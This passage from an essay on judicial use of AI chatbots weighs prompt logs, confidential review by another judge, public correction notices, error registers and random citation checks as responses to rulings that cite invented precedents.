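The log would help the builder only after she had discovered the fake precedent. If it showed that the judge had already decided against her and then asked for a supporting case, an appeal court might conclude that the fake precedent made no difference to the outcome. If it showed that the judge had asked the chatbot who should win, the builder would have a much stronger claim that no judge had decided her case. Litigants like the man convicted in Esquel need this kind of evidence where courts annul rulings only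 for proven harm.

A log is also better for careful judges than a label is. They avoid the disclosure penalty as long as their rulings hold up, and they can use the log to defend themselves if someone wrongly accuses them of letting AI decide.

Privacy is the main objection. A judge's questions to a chatbot may include doubts, half-formed views and arguments the judge tried and rejected. For this reason, courts don't normally hand over judges' notes or clerks' memos, and Chubut's top court would probably consider the log part of its judges' secret deliberations. Judges who expect strangers to read their questions may also ask fewer of them, or ask them on a personal phone. An intern willing to break a rule against using ChatGPT may be equally willing to use it where the court can't record it.

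Courts could protect most of this privacy by having a different judge read the log. That judge would answer a few specific questions, such as whether AI produced the disputed citation and whether anyone opened the cited case, and keep the rest confidential. Requiring proof of an error first would keep losing parties from routinely asking to see the log.

The court must still have the log by then. Dixon and colleagues advise judges to consider whether they have good reason to keep their prompt history or to delete it after each session. Deleting it can protect confidential information, but it also destroys the best evidence of how an error happened. Keeping it until the deadline for appeals has passed would be a reasonable compromise.

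### A public correction that keeps the original

The last policy applies only after someone has found an error. The court would have to publish a notice that identified each false passage, explained as far as possible how it got in, and stated whether the result had changed. The original ruling would stay on the docket, marked "withdrawn" on every page, and the court system would add the incident to a public register.

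This would not help the builder until someone spotted the fake case, perhaps another lawyer trying to cite it a year later. By then her time to appeal would have run out, so the notice would help her only if it also gave her a new deadline, say 30 days from publication.

A correction rule covers more mistakes than the other disclosure rules because it doesn't require proof that a judge used AI. It would apply both to a precedent that a lawyer's chatbot invented and to one that a clerk misremembered. The register could record whether AI's role in an error was confirmed, suspected or unknown, so courts could add the Quebec fraud judgment without establishing how the citations got there.

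If Judge Wingate in Mississippi had been required to list the errors in his first order and explain how they happened, someone might have checked the replacement more carefully and noticed that it cited a fake case.

A public list of errors could lower trust in the courts, as the count of wrongful convictions did in Norris and Mullinix's research. Courts could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by publishing the total number of rulings alongside the list. They can't expect to remove the effect altogether, and if errors are common, people are right to trust the courts less.

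A register could also discourage judges from admitting errors. If Hinchey's bill became law and New York adopted a register as well, a judge who found a fake case in one of their old rulings would have to publish the evidence for a misconduct complaint against themselves. A disciplinary commission could reduce this problem by treating judges who come forward far more leniently than those who wait for someone else to find the mistake. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it to NASA within ten days, although their reports are confidential and a court's correction can't be.

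Even a register of every known error would omit the errors nobody has found. To estimate how many go unnoticed, courts could check the citations in a random sample of rulings. If they checked 1,000 rulings and found invented precedents in three, the best estimate would be that 0.3% of all rulings contain them, with a plausible range of about 0.1% to 0.9%. This estimate would be imprecise, but no better one is currently available.

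### What rests on evidence and what on principle

The evidence is most useful for judging labels that disclose AI use, because the disclosure experiments tested something close to them. The known cases also suggest that disclosure rules help most when the losing side learns what to check while it can still act.

There is much less evidence on the other policies. Researchers have not tested whether people trust a court more when it publishes a correction than when it quietly replaces a ruling. Nor does anyone know how judges would respond to a log. They might use AI more carefully or switch to tools that the court can't see. Claims about these incentives are reasonable guesses.

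Some arguments for disclosure don't depend on such evidence. The builder should be able to respond to the material that decides her case, even if a survey showed that telling her about the chatbot made her trust the judge less. The public should also be able to see what a court ordered. Wingate's first order blocked enforcement of a state law for three days before he replaced it. Deleting such orders would be wrong even if an experiment found that it was the best way to protect a court's reputation.

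Secret deliberation is also a matter of principle. It lets judges change their minds and consider unpopular arguments without defending every thought in public. But it conflicts with a litigant's interest in knowing whether a person decided her case, and measuring public trust cannot settle which should take priority. Having another judge read the log is a compromise, which someone who cares strongly about either interest could reasonably reject.

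A court could combine these policies. It could skip labels for AI editing, give notice when AI supplies facts or law the court hasn't read, keep a log to consult after a proven error, and publicly correct every false authority, whether or not AI caused the error. The correction rule is probably the easiest to adopt first, since it requires no definition of AI and applies only when the court already knows of an error.

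A judge who looked up the case before signing would help the builder more than any of this. Courts could use software to check that every cited case exists, and have a person read the ones that matter. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits already use AI to check tens of thousands of appeal documents against their procedural and technical requirements, according to InternetUA. They could run a similar check on their own rulings.
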